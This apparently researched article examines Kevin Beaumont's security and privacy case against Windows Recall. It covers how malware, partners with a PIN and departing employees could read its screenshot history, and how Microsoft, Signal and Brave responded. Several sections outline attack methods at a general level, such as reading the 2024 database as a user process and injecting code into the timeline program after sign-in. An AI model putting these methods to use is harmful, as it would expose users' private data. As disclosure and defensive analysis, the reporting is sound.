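# Kevin Beaumont's case against Windows Recall and other AI features that store what users do

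## Who Kevin Beaumont is, what Recall records and how the dispute unfolded

Windows Recall is a feature of Windows 11 that takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search it later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 as a kind of photographic memory for the PC. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher and former Microsoft employee, began criticising it publicly within days. He argues that a searchable record of everything a person has viewed gives thieves one very valuable thing to steal, and that it endangers people at home as well as others who never agreed to appear in it. He thinks Windows should keep such a record only for users who ask for one. Microsoft withdrew the first version shortly before its planned launch and released a rebuilt one in April 2025. The dispute has continued over the rebuilt version.

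Beaumont writes the security blog DoublePulsar and uses the social network Mastodon to comment on events as they happen. He worked at Microsoft around 2020, as a Senior Threat Intelligence Analyst according to HITB's *Ex-Microsoft security expert torches Windows' new 'Recall' feature*. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, a question-and-answer blog post from the end of May 2024, he asked whether he was the former employee who hates Microsoft. He answered no and pointed to a post from earlier that month praising the company for making security its top priority.

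Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just told all staff by email to choose security whenever it conflicted with another goal. In his Mastodon thread on Recall, which ran through May and June 2024, Beaumont wrote that he had believed this commitment and now had concerns. The praise doesn't make his findings right, but it makes a standing grudge less likely and may partly explain his heated language. In the May post he advised Microsoft to "recall Recall and rework it to be the feature it deserves to be", and he did not ask it to abandon the idea.

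### What Recall captures

Recall officially requires a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a chip that can run AI models locally at a speed of at least 40 trillion operations per second. The Copilot+ name has caused much confusion because Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, and Recall is a different product. Beaumont usually wrote "Copilot+ Recall", and once had to explain to a reader that Recall wasn't Copilot.

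Recall first saves an image of the screen. Microsoft calls this a snapshot, a word Beaumont objected to because the image is simply a screenshot. Software on the PC then uses optical character recognition to extract the text from the image and writes it to a database. When the user later types a word or scrolls back along a timeline, Recall brings up the matching screen. More recent versions also match descriptions of pictures, so a search for "pie chart" can find a chart. All of this happens on the device, and Microsoft has maintained from the start that the images stay there. Beaumont accepted that the processing was local and counted it among the company's smart decisions.

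Besides text, the first version recorded user actions, such as minimising a window, and the websites a person visited. Other applications could add their own data. Beaumont reported in the thread that Recall set aside 75 gigabytes by default on a 512-gigabyte drive and 150 on a one-terabyte drive. He estimated that the larger allowance would hold well over six months of screenshots.

According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Recall did not save copy-protected content, such as films, or private browsing in "supported" browsers. In Beaumont's tests, Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's own browser, Edge, but not in Google Chrome, and it recorded Firefox and the Tor Browser at all times, including private windows. Users could tell Recall to ignore particular websites, but Beaumont found that this worked only in Edge.

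Recall stored passwords and bank details along with everything else. Microsoft warned in its FAQ, which Beaumont quoted in the thread, that Recall "does not perform content moderation" and would not hide this information. Recall kept its screenshot of an email after the user deleted the email, and it kept disappearing messages after they had vanished from the messaging app.

Recall captured bank statements but not copy-protected films, and Beaumont concluded that Microsoft had put corporate interests ahead of users' safety. His inference about motive is less certain, because copy protection can hide content from all kinds of screen-capture tools. Films may therefore have been exempt without anyone on the Recall team deciding to exempt them. The messaging app Signal later used copy protection to keep its own window out of Recall.

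The rebuilt version has a filter, on by default, for passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers. Microsoft says only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such details. Reporters at The Register tested it in August 2025. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, Recall left out the card-entry fields on Microsoft's shopping site and a bank account number, but saved the same bank's balance and deposit screens. The filter looks for particular kinds of data and was not meant to recognise everything a person would rather not keep.

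### The 2024 and 2025 designs

Most of the later argument turns on how Recall stores what it captures, and here the two versions differ greatly.

The 2024 version stored its images as ordinary JPEG files and its text, unencrypted, in an SQLite database, a format many programs can open. Both were in AppData, the folder where Windows programs keep a user's working files. Microsoft described the images as encrypted. Copilot+ PCs do encrypt their disks, but this encryption at rest protects the data if a laptop is stolen, and Windows decrypts it for whoever is logged in. Any program running under the user's account could therefore read the whole store without administrator rights, which security specialists call same-user access. Beaumont added in the thread that a program could also alter the images and text, and that Windows kept no log of who had read or changed them.

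Caution about these findings is reasonable because Beaumont had installed pre-release software on a PC without the required chip, weeks before any customer was due to have the software. A few days before the planned launch, he wrote in the thread that real Copilot+ PCs had some extra hardening, but that it was easy to get around and a few commands still opened the database on one.

The 2025 version uses a design that Microsoft published on 27 September 2024. According to the company's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall now encrypts the search index and each snapshot, with a separate key for every snapshot. A security chip in the PC protects the keys, which are also tied to the user's identity in Windows Hello, the sign-in system that uses a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Only code inside an enclave can use the keys. The enclave is an area of memory that Windows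 isolates from the rest of the machine, including programs with administrator rights.

Users must sign in with Windows Hello before they can search. The enclave then runs the query, decrypts the matches and passes them to the Recall window. The permission expires after a while, and the enclave limits the rate of requests. Both measures are meant to hinder malware that waits for the user to sign in and then uses that access. Setting up Recall requires a face or a fingerprint, but a PIN also works afterwards so that a broken sensor doesn't lock people out of their data. Beaumont targeted that fallback in his 2025 tests. Recall also checks that the PC has the required protections, and users can remove the feature.

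This design is far stronger than a readable file in the user's own folder, but it has one limit. Microsoft says the window where the user views results runs outside the enclave, and classes that window as untrusted. Anything the user views must therefore leave the protected area, and researchers concentrated on that transfer in 2026.

### From announcement to release

Microsoft presented Recall on 20 May 2024. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* listed it first among several AI features for the new machines, with a preview planned for 18 June. Within days, Beaumont published his first blog post on it, *How the new Microsoft Recall feature fundamentally undermines Windows security*. He did not yet have the software and based his argument on what Microsoft had announced. Muffett, a milder sceptic, linked to the post in a short blog entry with the same title, which called Recall a fragile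 proposition, but did not think it inherently disastrous. Britain's data-protection regulator opened an inquiry around the same time.

Beaumont's second post, written as questions and answers, came at the end of the month. Willison (2024) linked to it on 1 June with a summary of how Recall worked. By then Beaumont had the software running, so he could describe its files and folders, and he had copied his own data off a test machine. Within days another researcher released TotalRecall, a tool that automated the copying.

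Microsoft declined to comment for about a week. On 7 June it announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, that opening it would require Windows Hello, and that it would encrypt the search database and decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in. "Turns out speaking out works," Beaumont wrote in the thread. He still advised people not to enable Recall, and said he would believe in the encryption when he saw it.

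Beaumont never got to check that version on customers' machines, because on 13 June Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch, five days before the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale. Microsoft said Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. Beaumont called this "a sane conclusion". The same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Recall was a good example of secure design. Beaumont, who was watching, thought Smith had got almost every detail wrong.

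Outside researchers got their first look at Recall only weeks before the launch because, according to press reports Beaumont cited, Microsoft had developed it in secret and skipped the usual public testing with Insiders.

It is hard to say how much of the retreat was due to Beaumont. He pointed out that videos about Recall on YouTube and TikTok had been overwhelmingly negative before he took notice of it. His contribution was technical detail, which he provided while Microsoft was assuring journalists that nobody could steal the data remotely. Microsoft later published *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), which thanks the security community in general terms for "shaping Recall" and invites its members to report flaws for a reward.

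That post marked Recall's return. Microsoft had first promised it to testers for October, as Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms Windows Recall for Copilot+ PCs is still coming* reported. It arrived on 22 November 2024 for PCs with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips and on 6 December for those with AMD and Intel chips. Microsoft now removed Recall by default from PCs managed by an employer or school.

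A near-final test version followed in April 2025, and Beaumont tried it. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* quotes his complaint that nobody had published research on Recall in almost a year, while news articles repeated Microsoft's assurance that it was now secure. He found that set-up and security had improved, but that applications still could not opt out of being recorded. On 25 April, Microsoft announced in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) that Recall, still labelled "preview", was generally available on Copilot+ PCs. The rollout was to take about a month, with the European Economic Area to follow later in 2025.

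### Recall's reach in late 2026

Recall is still available and stays off until the user turns it on, but Microsoft's plans for it are unclear. In January 2026 the news site Windows Central, citing people familiar with Microsoft's thinking, reported that the company was reconsidering its AI features in Windows. Thurrott's *Microsoft is walking back Windows 11’s AI overload* summarised the report, and its headline named Recall among the features under review. When GeekWire (2026) asked in April about Recall's future availability, Microsoft's representatives pointed to two old blog posts. By October the company was testing a separate app that takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

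The Copilot+ name is also falling out of use. *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (Giret, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft did not use the name to market its latest Surface computers. Windows Central, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026), traced the damage to the brand to the discovery that Recall was insecure. Beaumont had predicted similar damage in May 2024, writing that Microsoft would probably "set fire to the entire Copilot brand".

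GeekWire put the share of Windows 11 PCs that can run Recall at under 10 percent in April 2026. The number of people who use it must be smaller, because users have to switch it on. Sales of Copilot+ PCs began slowly. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that they made up 2.3 percent of Windows machines sold in the first quarter of 2025. Microsoft's figure for the preceding holiday season was 15 percent, but it counted only premium-priced laptops in the United States. Windows Latest (2026) noted in June that almost every new Windows laptop now meets the requirements. The share of PCs able to run Recall will therefore rise as people replace their old machines, whether or not the new ones carry the Copilot+ name.

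## Theft by malware when everything is in one store

An infostealer is malware that automatically copies passwords and other valuable data from a computer and sends them to criminals. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, says the usual targets are passwords and banking details in its press release *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). Criminals also trade session information, the data that keeps a browser signed in to a website. SecurityWeek compares a thief who uses stolen logins to an invited guest, because the thief doesn't have to break in.

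In the first post of his thread, Beaumont wrote that Microsoft was building "essentially an infostealer" into Windows. This is not literally true, because Recall collects data but doesn't send it to anyone, so a thief would still have to get it out. In the rest of the post, Beaumont argued more narrowly that criminals using Redline, a well-known infostealer, could already take the passwords saved in a browser, and that on a PC with Recall they could take three months of everything the user had typed and viewed.

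A reader replied to Beaumont that Microsoft could hardly have come up with a better honeypot for malware. A data honeypot in this sense is a store that attracts thieves because so much valuable data is in one place, although security specialists normally use "honeypot" for a decoy system that lures attackers so that defenders can watch them. The word fits Beaumont's view, but he didn't use it in his question-and-answer post of May 2024 or in his own messages in the thread. Willison made the same point without the word, noting that malware could now target a single file.

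Infostealers are very common. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials between January and June 2026, or roughly 230 credentials per device. The number of devices was 27 percent higher than in the previous six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*. Flashpoint sells intelligence about these thefts and counts what it can see in criminal markets, so its totals are estimates. Police have a smaller but firmer figure from a single operation in June, in which Europol and national forces recovered 27 million stolen credentials, according to Fadilpašić's *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered* (2026). One of the operation's three targets was StealC, among the most prolific infostealers in Flashpoint's data.

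### The argument as Beaumont made it in 2024

Beaumont's argument has four premises:

1. Infostealers harvest data automatically from very large numbers of PCs.
2. Recall gathers months of a user's activity in one structured store.
3. Encryption at rest does not stop a program that runs under the user's own account.
4. The theft is over before security software can stop it.

He concluded that an ordinary infection would do far more harm on a PC with Recall than on one without it.

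Infostealers are known to work at scale, but some people disputed that this mattered for Recall. In his May post, Beaumont raised the objection that once a hacker can run code on your PC, it's "already game over". He answered that criminals have too many victims to go through each machine by hand, so they let software scrape what it can find automatically, such as stored passwords, and resell the results in online marketplaces. Even if a thief could take anything from an infected PC, most of what its owner has done on it is of no use to the thief, because nobody has the time to look. Recall would let the same software collect all of that within seconds.

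A stronger version of the objection appears in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (Tsai, 2024), which collects early reactions to the feature. One reader commented that an intruder with access to all your files could install a keylogger and record the screen anyway. Another replied that such tools may need higher privileges than the user has, and that access to past activity is valuable in itself. A thief could recover deleted emails from months earlier, or the QR codes that people scan to set up one-time passcodes. The point about past activity is the better one, because a screen recorder captures nothing from before the infection. It would have to stay hidden for months to gather what Recall would give a thief on the first day.

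The form of the data matters as well as the amount. In the 2024 version, Recall sorted the text by application and used the same layout on every PC, so a criminal could write one search for, say, card numbers and run it on every stolen copy. Beaumont thought criminals could easily modify existing infostealers to steal Recall data. He also expected the marketplaces that sell stolen passwords to start selling customer records taken from employees' screens.

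Zac Bowden, a journalist at Windows Central, thought the outrage "somewhat overblown". In a passage Tsai quotes, he pointed out that all of a person's files are unencrypted while the PC is in use, and that most people don't worry constantly about malware copying their documents and pictures. This is correct about Windows, which generally lets a program read whatever its user can read. But Bowden conceded that Recall would also expose information the user had deleted, or had seen on screen and never saved. Beaumont's examples were of this kind, such as a deleted email or a disappearing message in Signal. Before Recall, once these were gone, the PC usually had no file of them for malware to find.

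Encryption did not stop programs running under the user's account from reading the 2024 store, and others soon confirmed Beaumont's finding. Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, wrote TotalRecall, which automated copying the data. In one sample run it found 133 captured windows and 36 images, and a search for "password" gave 22 results. The tool at first needed administrator rights, but Hagenah soon updated it to work without them. Another tool, run from a Linux computer, could then fetch the data over the internet. Microsoft had also said that only the user could open the store, but Ars Technica logged in to the same PC as a different user and could read the first user's database and screenshots.

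### The 2024 theft test

Beaumont tested whether security software would stop a theft in time by running an off-the-shelf infostealer on a test machine protected by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for organisations. Defender detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to start automatic remediation. By then, he wrote, his Recall data was "already long gone".

Malware could plausibly steal months of Recall's text in seconds because the text takes up so little space. Beaumont reported that the database compressed well and that several days of work came to about 90 kilobytes. If "several" means five, that is 18 kilobytes a day, or about 3.2 megabytes over six months, which would take 2.6 seconds to upload at 10 megabits a second. If "several" means three, the upload would take a little over four seconds.

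These numbers come from one machine and leave out the images, which are far larger. In ten minutes the same connection could send 750 megabytes, which is more than 200 times the size of the text but only one percent of the 75 gigabytes that Recall set aside on a 512-gigabyte drive. Sending all 75 gigabytes would take almost 17 hours. A thief with ten minutes could take all of the text and a small selection of the images. For most criminal purposes the text is probably enough, since it is the part that software can search for passwords and account numbers.

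One run on one machine is not enough to tell how long Defender usually takes to respond, and Beaumont did not name the infostealer or describe his settings. A security product that blocked the malware before it started would have prevented the theft. But the exact delay hardly matters, because stealing the text took a few seconds, and a response after one minute instead of ten would still have been too late.

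### What the rebuilt version changed

Beaumont tried the rebuilt version in April 2025 and judged it "much better from a security and privacy point of view". The break-in he reported that month involved a person guessing his PIN, not malware.

The new design deals with the weakness he had exploited. A program that only copies the files now gets encrypted data it can't read. To get readable data, it has to wait for the user to sign in and unlock the enclave, or get the user to do so.

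This can also give security products more time to stop a theft. In 2024 the thief needed only seconds after infection. Now days might pass before the user next opens Recall, so a product that responds within ten minutes could be quick enough. The rest of the argument has changed less. Infostealers have become more common, and Recall still keeps months of activity in one place, although a filter now leaves out some passwords and card numbers.

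On 11 March 2026 Beaumont returned to the subject on Mastodon. "Yep, you can just read the database as a user process," he wrote, in words that CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) quotes. He added that the database contained undisclosed fields for tracking the user's activity, and that no antivirus or EDR alerts had appeared. (EDR, endpoint detection and response, is software that watches a computer for suspicious behaviour.)

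The quoted words don't make clear whether Beaumont had read decrypted content, so they don't establish a repeat of 2024. He may have read the database after signing in to Recall, when the enclave releases data. He may also have seen only the parts that are readable without signing in, which would also fit his mention of undisclosed fields. CSO Online says he reached "a similar conclusion" to Hagenah, whose method depends on the user signing in. The remark is therefore good evidence that an ordinary program can access the database unnoticed, but weak evidence that the encryption fails to protect its contents.

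The missing alerts in 2026 are also hard to compare with the 2024 test, which used known malware that Defender could recognise. If Beaumont used his own program in 2026, security software could have detected it only by its behaviour, and it is not unusual for a program to read a file as the logged-in user.

### TotalRecall Reloaded

The evidence about decrypted content comes from Hagenah, who published TotalRecall Reloaded, a successor to his first tool, with its source code in April 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he did not break the encryption, and that he called it sound and the enclave "rock solid".

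Hagenah targeted the program that draws the Recall timeline, which handles decrypted data outside the enclave. He found that Windows does little to keep the user's other programs from getting into it. His tool needs no administrator rights. It places its own code inside the timeline program, waits until the user has signed in and then requests the data from Recall in the normal way. Recall treats the request as coming from its own window.

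Malware does not have to wait for the user to open Recall. According to Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026), it can bring up the real Windows security prompt itself, and the user may well approve it. This reduces the extra time that the new design gives defenders, though an unexpected prompt might also make a careful user suspicious.

Hagenah says the tool can extract everything Recall has ever captured, which is much more than the user has asked to see. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* takes its headline from his summary of the problem. To show a user one old screenshot, Recall has to let that decrypted screenshot leave the enclave, but it does not obviously need a way for the whole history to leave.

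Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could quickly add protections to the timeline program, which would block his particular method. A lasting solution, he said, would be to draw the timeline inside a protected process, or to combine the images for display without letting the raw data leave the protected area. He admitted this would be a bigger job. Until Microsoft does it, he expects that "someone will find a way in".

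### Microsoft's reply

Hagenah sent Microsoft his source code and instructions on 6 March 2026. The company opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April as "not a vulnerability". It told him the behaviour fell within Recall's documented security design. A spokesman later said the behaviour did not represent "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data".

Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a separation between parts of a system that it commits to defending. If someone finds a way across, Microsoft treats it as a flaw and normally fixes it. Two programs running under the same user's account have no such boundary between them, because Windows intentionally lets them interact. Antivirus software relies on this, as Tech Brew notes. Microsoft's finding is consistent with that definition, because the user has signed in and a program acting for the user has received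 the user's data.

Beaumont had come across the same definition in 2024. When people told him that a Windows permission prompt protected the Recall folder, he pointed out that Microsoft did not consider the prompt a security boundary. The term describes what Microsoft has promised to repair and is a poor guide to what an infostealer can take.

It is fairer to judge Recall by what Microsoft promised for it. Microsoft said the new design restricted attempts by malware to "ride along" when a user signs in. Hagenah argues that his tool does exactly that. Microsoft replies that the time-out and the cap on requests "limit the impact of malicious queries". According to Hagenah, the tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then takes everything. Windows Central adds that the access can last long after the user has stopped using Recall. Microsoft promised only to restrict such attacks, and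 it may have made them slower or more awkward. But if malware can still take the whole history after one sign-in, the limits do little to protect the victim.

Microsoft says that snapshots are available only after the user signs in with Windows Hello, but Hagenah also reported that a standard user account could extract the most recent screenshots and some metadata without any sign-in. The same account could delete the entire store, which might hamper an investigation after an attack. iTnews lists these findings separately from the report that Microsoft closed on 3 April, so the "not a vulnerability" verdict may not cover them. A few recent screenshots would give a thief much less than six months of text, but the thief would not need the user's help to get them.

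### Whether criminals have stolen Recall data

No documented theft of Recall data by criminals has come to light. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall* (2026) comes closest to reporting one. It states that malicious hackers have already written code to copy Recall's screenshots and send them to a remote server, but it names no malware or victim. It refers readers to Beaumont's technical overview for the procedure, so it may be describing what researchers have shown to be possible.

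The lack of known thefts of Recall data is weak evidence that the data is safe. People whose passwords turn up in a criminal market seldom learn exactly what else the malware took. So few people have Recall that someone who writes infostealers for millions of machines also gains little by targeting it.

In June 2024, Windows Central thought malware aimed at Recall was unlikely, and Beaumont said the site was wrong. He was thinking of a version that Microsoft would turn on for everyone who bought a new PC, with a store that any program could read. Microsoft never released that version, so his prediction about it can't be tested. Hagenah accepts that Recall's limited reach reduces the danger of mass theft, but he considers attacks on selected people "absolutely realistic", since a criminal who wants one person's history has a reason to wait for that person to sign in. He says he published his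 code so that makers of security software could learn to detect the method before criminals used it, although criminals can read the code too.

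## Abuse victims and other people who never agreed to be recorded

Even without malware, someone who lives with the owner of a PC may open its Recall history and read months of what the owner did on the PC. Even if nobody misuses the history, it holds messages and records about other people, who had no say in whether Recall was on.

### Someone in the same house

In 2024 Beaumont raised domestic abuse only by reporting other people's concerns. He wrote in his May post that he was "not a privacy person or a legal person", but that privacy specialists he had spoken to were extremely worried about abusive households. He later told Eva Galperin, a digital-rights campaigner at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that he hadn't known enough to speak about privacy and was glad that she and others had spoken about it.

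Beaumont wrote that many people use a home PC to play games, watch pornography and make mistakes they would rather forget. He said it would frighten them that others with access to the device could look all of this up.

Galperin and others raised the risk of abuse directly. Meyer (2024) reported her objection two days after Microsoft announced Recall, along with the point that families share computers and logins. The novelist Charles Stross, in a passage Tsai quotes, warned that abusers could search a victim's PC for signs of seeking help. These were predictions, since nobody could yet buy a PC with Recall.

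The 2024 design made these abuse scenarios more plausible because one account could read another's store. Giving each family member a separate account would not have kept their histories apart. The rebuilt version blocks that access, but it can't keep out someone who can sign in as the owner.

In April 2025 Beaumont reported that his partner had guessed his PIN and was reading his old Signal conversations within five minutes. This is one case, and the PIN was weak, but a partner is the kind of person who might guess it. Microsoft relies partly on what Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* calls "anti-hammering protections", which limit repeated attempts. These hinder a stranger who has to work through the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, but someone who knows the owner's birthdays and habits may need only a few guesses.

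A longer PIN would be harder to guess, but it wouldn't protect a victim whose partner has watched them type it or demands to know it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash* points out that the PIN is often the same one that unlocks the PC, and that household members may share it for convenience. When they do, the extra sign-in adds almost no protection.

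Someone who knows the PIN doesn't have to be in the house to read the Recall timeline. In December 2024 the journalist Avram Piltch opened his own timeline from another computer through TeamViewer, a common remote-access program, as he described in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. He found the same weakness in a second test, which The Register published in August 2025, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. Piltch was connecting to his own PC, so he did not show that a stranger could get in. But a partner who set up the family computer might have left a remote-access program on it, and could use it to keep reading the timeline after moving out.

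### Whether an abuser needs Recall

One objection is that an abuser with the PC and the PIN can already read the victim's messages and could install spyware. This is largely right about the present. Spyware may reveal more than Recall because, unlike Recall, it can record private browsing and run on a phone. Someone who already controls all of a victim's devices gains little from Recall.

Recall would also show an abuser what the victim did in the past, as it would show a thief, and its records may go back months before the abuser became suspicious. A person in danger may well delete an email to a lawyer or use disappearing messages to talk to a friend. Beaumont's point that deleted material stays in Recall matters most here, because the victim would have to remember to delete it there too.

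By default, Recall keeps snapshots until they begin to fill the storage, but TechRepublic says users can set a limit such as 30 or 180 days, delete everything from one app, or clear the past hour, day or month. These tools suit someone who knows that Recall is on and has time alone with the PC. Deleting snapshots also leaves a gap in the timeline, which a suspicious partner might ask about.

An abuser who uses spyware has to find and install it, and antivirus software may detect it. Recall is part of Windows and comes with a search box.

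An abuser might also turn Recall on without telling the victim. An icon on the taskbar is supposed to show that Recall is running, but Beaumont found in 2025 that the icon had disappeared from his PC while Recall was still recording. It came back after a restart. This was probably a bug, but anyone relying on the icon would have had no warning.

One reader of Beaumont's thread had learned not to press only a product's biggest security problem, because once the company fixes it, the remaining concerns sound like excuses. The reader gave domestic abuse as an example of such a concern. Something similar happened with Recall. Microsoft's redesign concentrated on keeping out malware and other accounts, but Windows treats a partner who knows the PIN as the owner.

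### What the sensitive-data filter catches

Microsoft's main safeguard on what Recall stores is the filter for passwords, card numbers and identity numbers. Piltch ran both of the best-known tests of this filter, so they are not independent, but together they show how it behaved over about eight months. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* and BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025) give details of the second test.

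| On the screen | What Recall did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and login in Notepad, beside the words "Capital One Visa" | Saved them | Tom's Hardware |
| Loan application in a PDF, with a Social Security number | Saved it | Tom's Hardware |
| Payment pages of two online shops | Left out the card details | Tom's Hardware |
| Social Security number labelled "My SS#" | Left it out | Tom's Guide |
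| The same number labelled "Soc. #" | Saved it | Tom's Guide |
| List of usernames and passwords without labels | Saved it | PC Gamer |
| Imitation payment page without phrases such as "Enter payment information" | Saved the card details | BornCity |
| PayPal | Saved the username, left out the password and transactions | BornCity |
| Passport photo, fully visible | Left it out | BornCity |
| Passport photo, partly covered by a window | Saved the visible part | BornCity |

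The filter seems to depend heavily on labels such as "password" or "pay". It usually worked when one was on the screen and often failed when none was. Piltch designed his examples to find mistakes, so they don't show how often the filter fails in ordinary use. But he says people do type card numbers into plain text files and fill in PDF forms. Microsoft responded to the first test by promising to improve the filter and asking users to report what it missed.

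Even a perfect filter for details such as card numbers would do little for an abuse victim. It would not block a search for a refuge or a message from a friend who is ill, because neither contains such details. The filter reduces the risk of fraud, but an abuser is more likely to want to read the victim's conversations.

### Disappearing messages

Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps can delete a message from both people's devices after a set time, but they can't delete a screenshot of it that Recall has saved as a separate file. End-to-end encryption doesn't stop Recall from saving the message either, because it protects the message on its way between devices, and Recall captures the readable text on the recipient's screen.

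Beaumont tested Recall with a self-deleting message containing an unpublished photo of a famous friend. Recall on his own PC saved the photo and indexed it under the friend's name, according to his April 2025 blog post, quoted in Landymore's *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages*. Beaumont added that if the recipient had been using Recall, their PC would have done the same, and the image could have been exported later. The test shows that a photo meant to vanish can become a searchable record of someone who took no part in the conversation. The friend's fame may have helped Recall identify them, so the test doesn't show that Recall can name an ordinary person from their face.

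Disappearing messages have never offered much protection against a disloyal recipient, who could always take a screenshot or photograph the screen. They are more useful when the recipient is honest and someone else later steals or searches the device. Recall removes that protection without either person deciding to keep the messages. As Stross told another reader in Beaumont's thread, emails and texts sent in confidence could now end up in another person's Recall database, where hackers could search them and a court could order their disclosure.

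Beaumont advised people to check whether a Windows PC user has Recall enabled before discussing anything sensitive with them. This is sensible but hard to follow. In a group chat, the sender has to ask everyone and trust their answers. Someone who has Recall off today may also turn it on next week, then scroll back through the conversation and let Recall capture the old messages.

### Employers and their customers

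A company can lose control of its data in the same way. Many employers let staff read work email on their own computers, a policy known as "bring your own device". When someone leaves, the employer cuts off their access and uses management software to remove business data from the computer. Beaumont pointed out in June 2024 that neither step deletes what Recall has saved.

He developed the scenario in 2025. An employee in a sensitive job leaves after a dispute, and her home PC still has six months of searchable screenshots, including emails, chats, documents and images from video calls. Even if the employer has set its office software, Microsoft 365, not to store documents locally, Recall keeps images of them because it saves the screen and doesn't need the file. The rebuilt version's encryption doesn't help the employer either, because the former employee is the authorised user.

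One reader thought the employer should obviously wipe the device. Beaumont replied that most organisations with such policies have no right to wipe people's home PCs, and that a malicious employee would already have removed the management software. Others concluded that employers should stop allowing personal Windows PCs for work. That would solve the problem, but employers would have to buy everyone a work computer.

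A dishonest employee could already copy files or photograph the screen, but she had to choose what to take before she lost access. With Recall, she can choose after she leaves. Another reader, Martijn Vos, wrote that deliberate leaks are almost impossible to stop, but that Recall makes accidental ones trivially easy. Even an honest employee who used Recall to find old recipes and receipts could keep a former employer's secrets without knowing it.

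Some companies try to avoid this by keeping the data off the home PC. With Citrix, for example, an employee sees a work desktop in a window while the programs run on the company's servers. Beaumont found in 2025 that Recall recorded these sessions even when Citrix's protection against screen capture was on. Microsoft says in *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* that providers of remote-access programs control how they implement such protection, and tells customers to ask the provider or add a filter for the program. Beaumont didn't give his Citrix version or settings, so a different set-up might have blocked Recall. But the employer can't easily check what an employee's own PC is saving. A reader who used Citrix from home to see client data feared a fine of up to 250,000 Swiss francs.

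Recall can also record the details of clients and customers when employees open their records. In May 2024 Beaumont predicted "AI powered super breaches", in which criminals would steal Recall data from many employees' PCs and assemble customer records from it. The company that held the records might never know, because the thieves would take copies of what appeared on employees' screens without touching its database. The public would blame the company, but its logs would show only staff opening files as normal, which would give it nothing to investigate.

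Such a breach would expose only the records that staff had opened, but a clerk who looked at 50 insurance files a day would open about 6,000 in six months. Beaumont assumed, however, that Recall would be on by default at work. Microsoft has since removed it by default from PCs that employers manage, and Beaumont reports that the company's data-protection product, Purview, offers finer controls over what Recall saves, which Microsoft sells. The remaining danger is mostly on home PCs and in small firms that don't manage their machines, so breaches on the scale he predicted are much less likely.

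### How apps keep themselves out of Recall

Recall users can exclude particular apps and websites and delete everything already saved from them, but the people they talk to can't do either on the user's computer. Only an app's maker can protect both sides of a conversation, as Signal tried to do in May 2025.

jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, explains that the Windows 11 version of Signal now marks its window as copy-protected, like a film. Any program that captures the screen, including Recall, then gets a black rectangle where the conversation should be. Beaumont tested the block and reported that it worked. He added that other developers could copy the method, because Signal publishes its code.

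The setting covers only the computer it is on. Since it is on by default, it should also protect messages on a recipient's Windows 11 PC if the recipient has an up-to-date version and hasn't turned it off. The sender can't check this. The setting also doesn't remove snapshots that Recall took before the update.

The Brave browser followed in July 2025 with a more precise method that still allows ordinary screenshots. Recall already skips private browsing windows in browsers that support this, so Brave marks all of its windows as private. Signal had no equivalent, and jlund argues that a private messaging app deserves at least as much caution as a private browser window.

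Copy protection also blocks screenshots that Signal's users take for good reasons, and it may stop screen readers and magnifiers from working for people with impaired sight. Signal therefore lets users turn it off after a warning. Signal complains that Microsoft created the problem and left each developer to find a workaround, which makes some users choose between privacy and accessibility. Apps without a workaround remain exposed to Recall.

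Microsoft could fairly say that the copy-protection flag was available all along, and that it told developers in its documentation that the flag works against Recall. It could also argue that people who turn on Recall want a complete record, and that apps shouldn't leave gaps in it. But a control specific to Recall could let the user make the final choice, as Signal's setting does, without blocking every other kind of screen capture. When Goodin (2025) asked Microsoft why developers had no such control and whether it planned to add one, the company did not immediately respond.

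## Why he wants such features off by default, and his criticism of Copilot in Windows

A company can call a feature "optional" whether it is opt-in, meaning off until the user turns it on, or opt-out, meaning on until the user turns it off. Microsoft used the word for Recall in May 2024, when it planned to turn Recall on for everyone who bought a Copilot+ PC. Beaumont called this "wordsmithing", because people could disable Recall but had no say in whether it started. He wanted Microsoft to be "super clear" about Recall so that customers could make an informed choice.

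### The 2024 defaults

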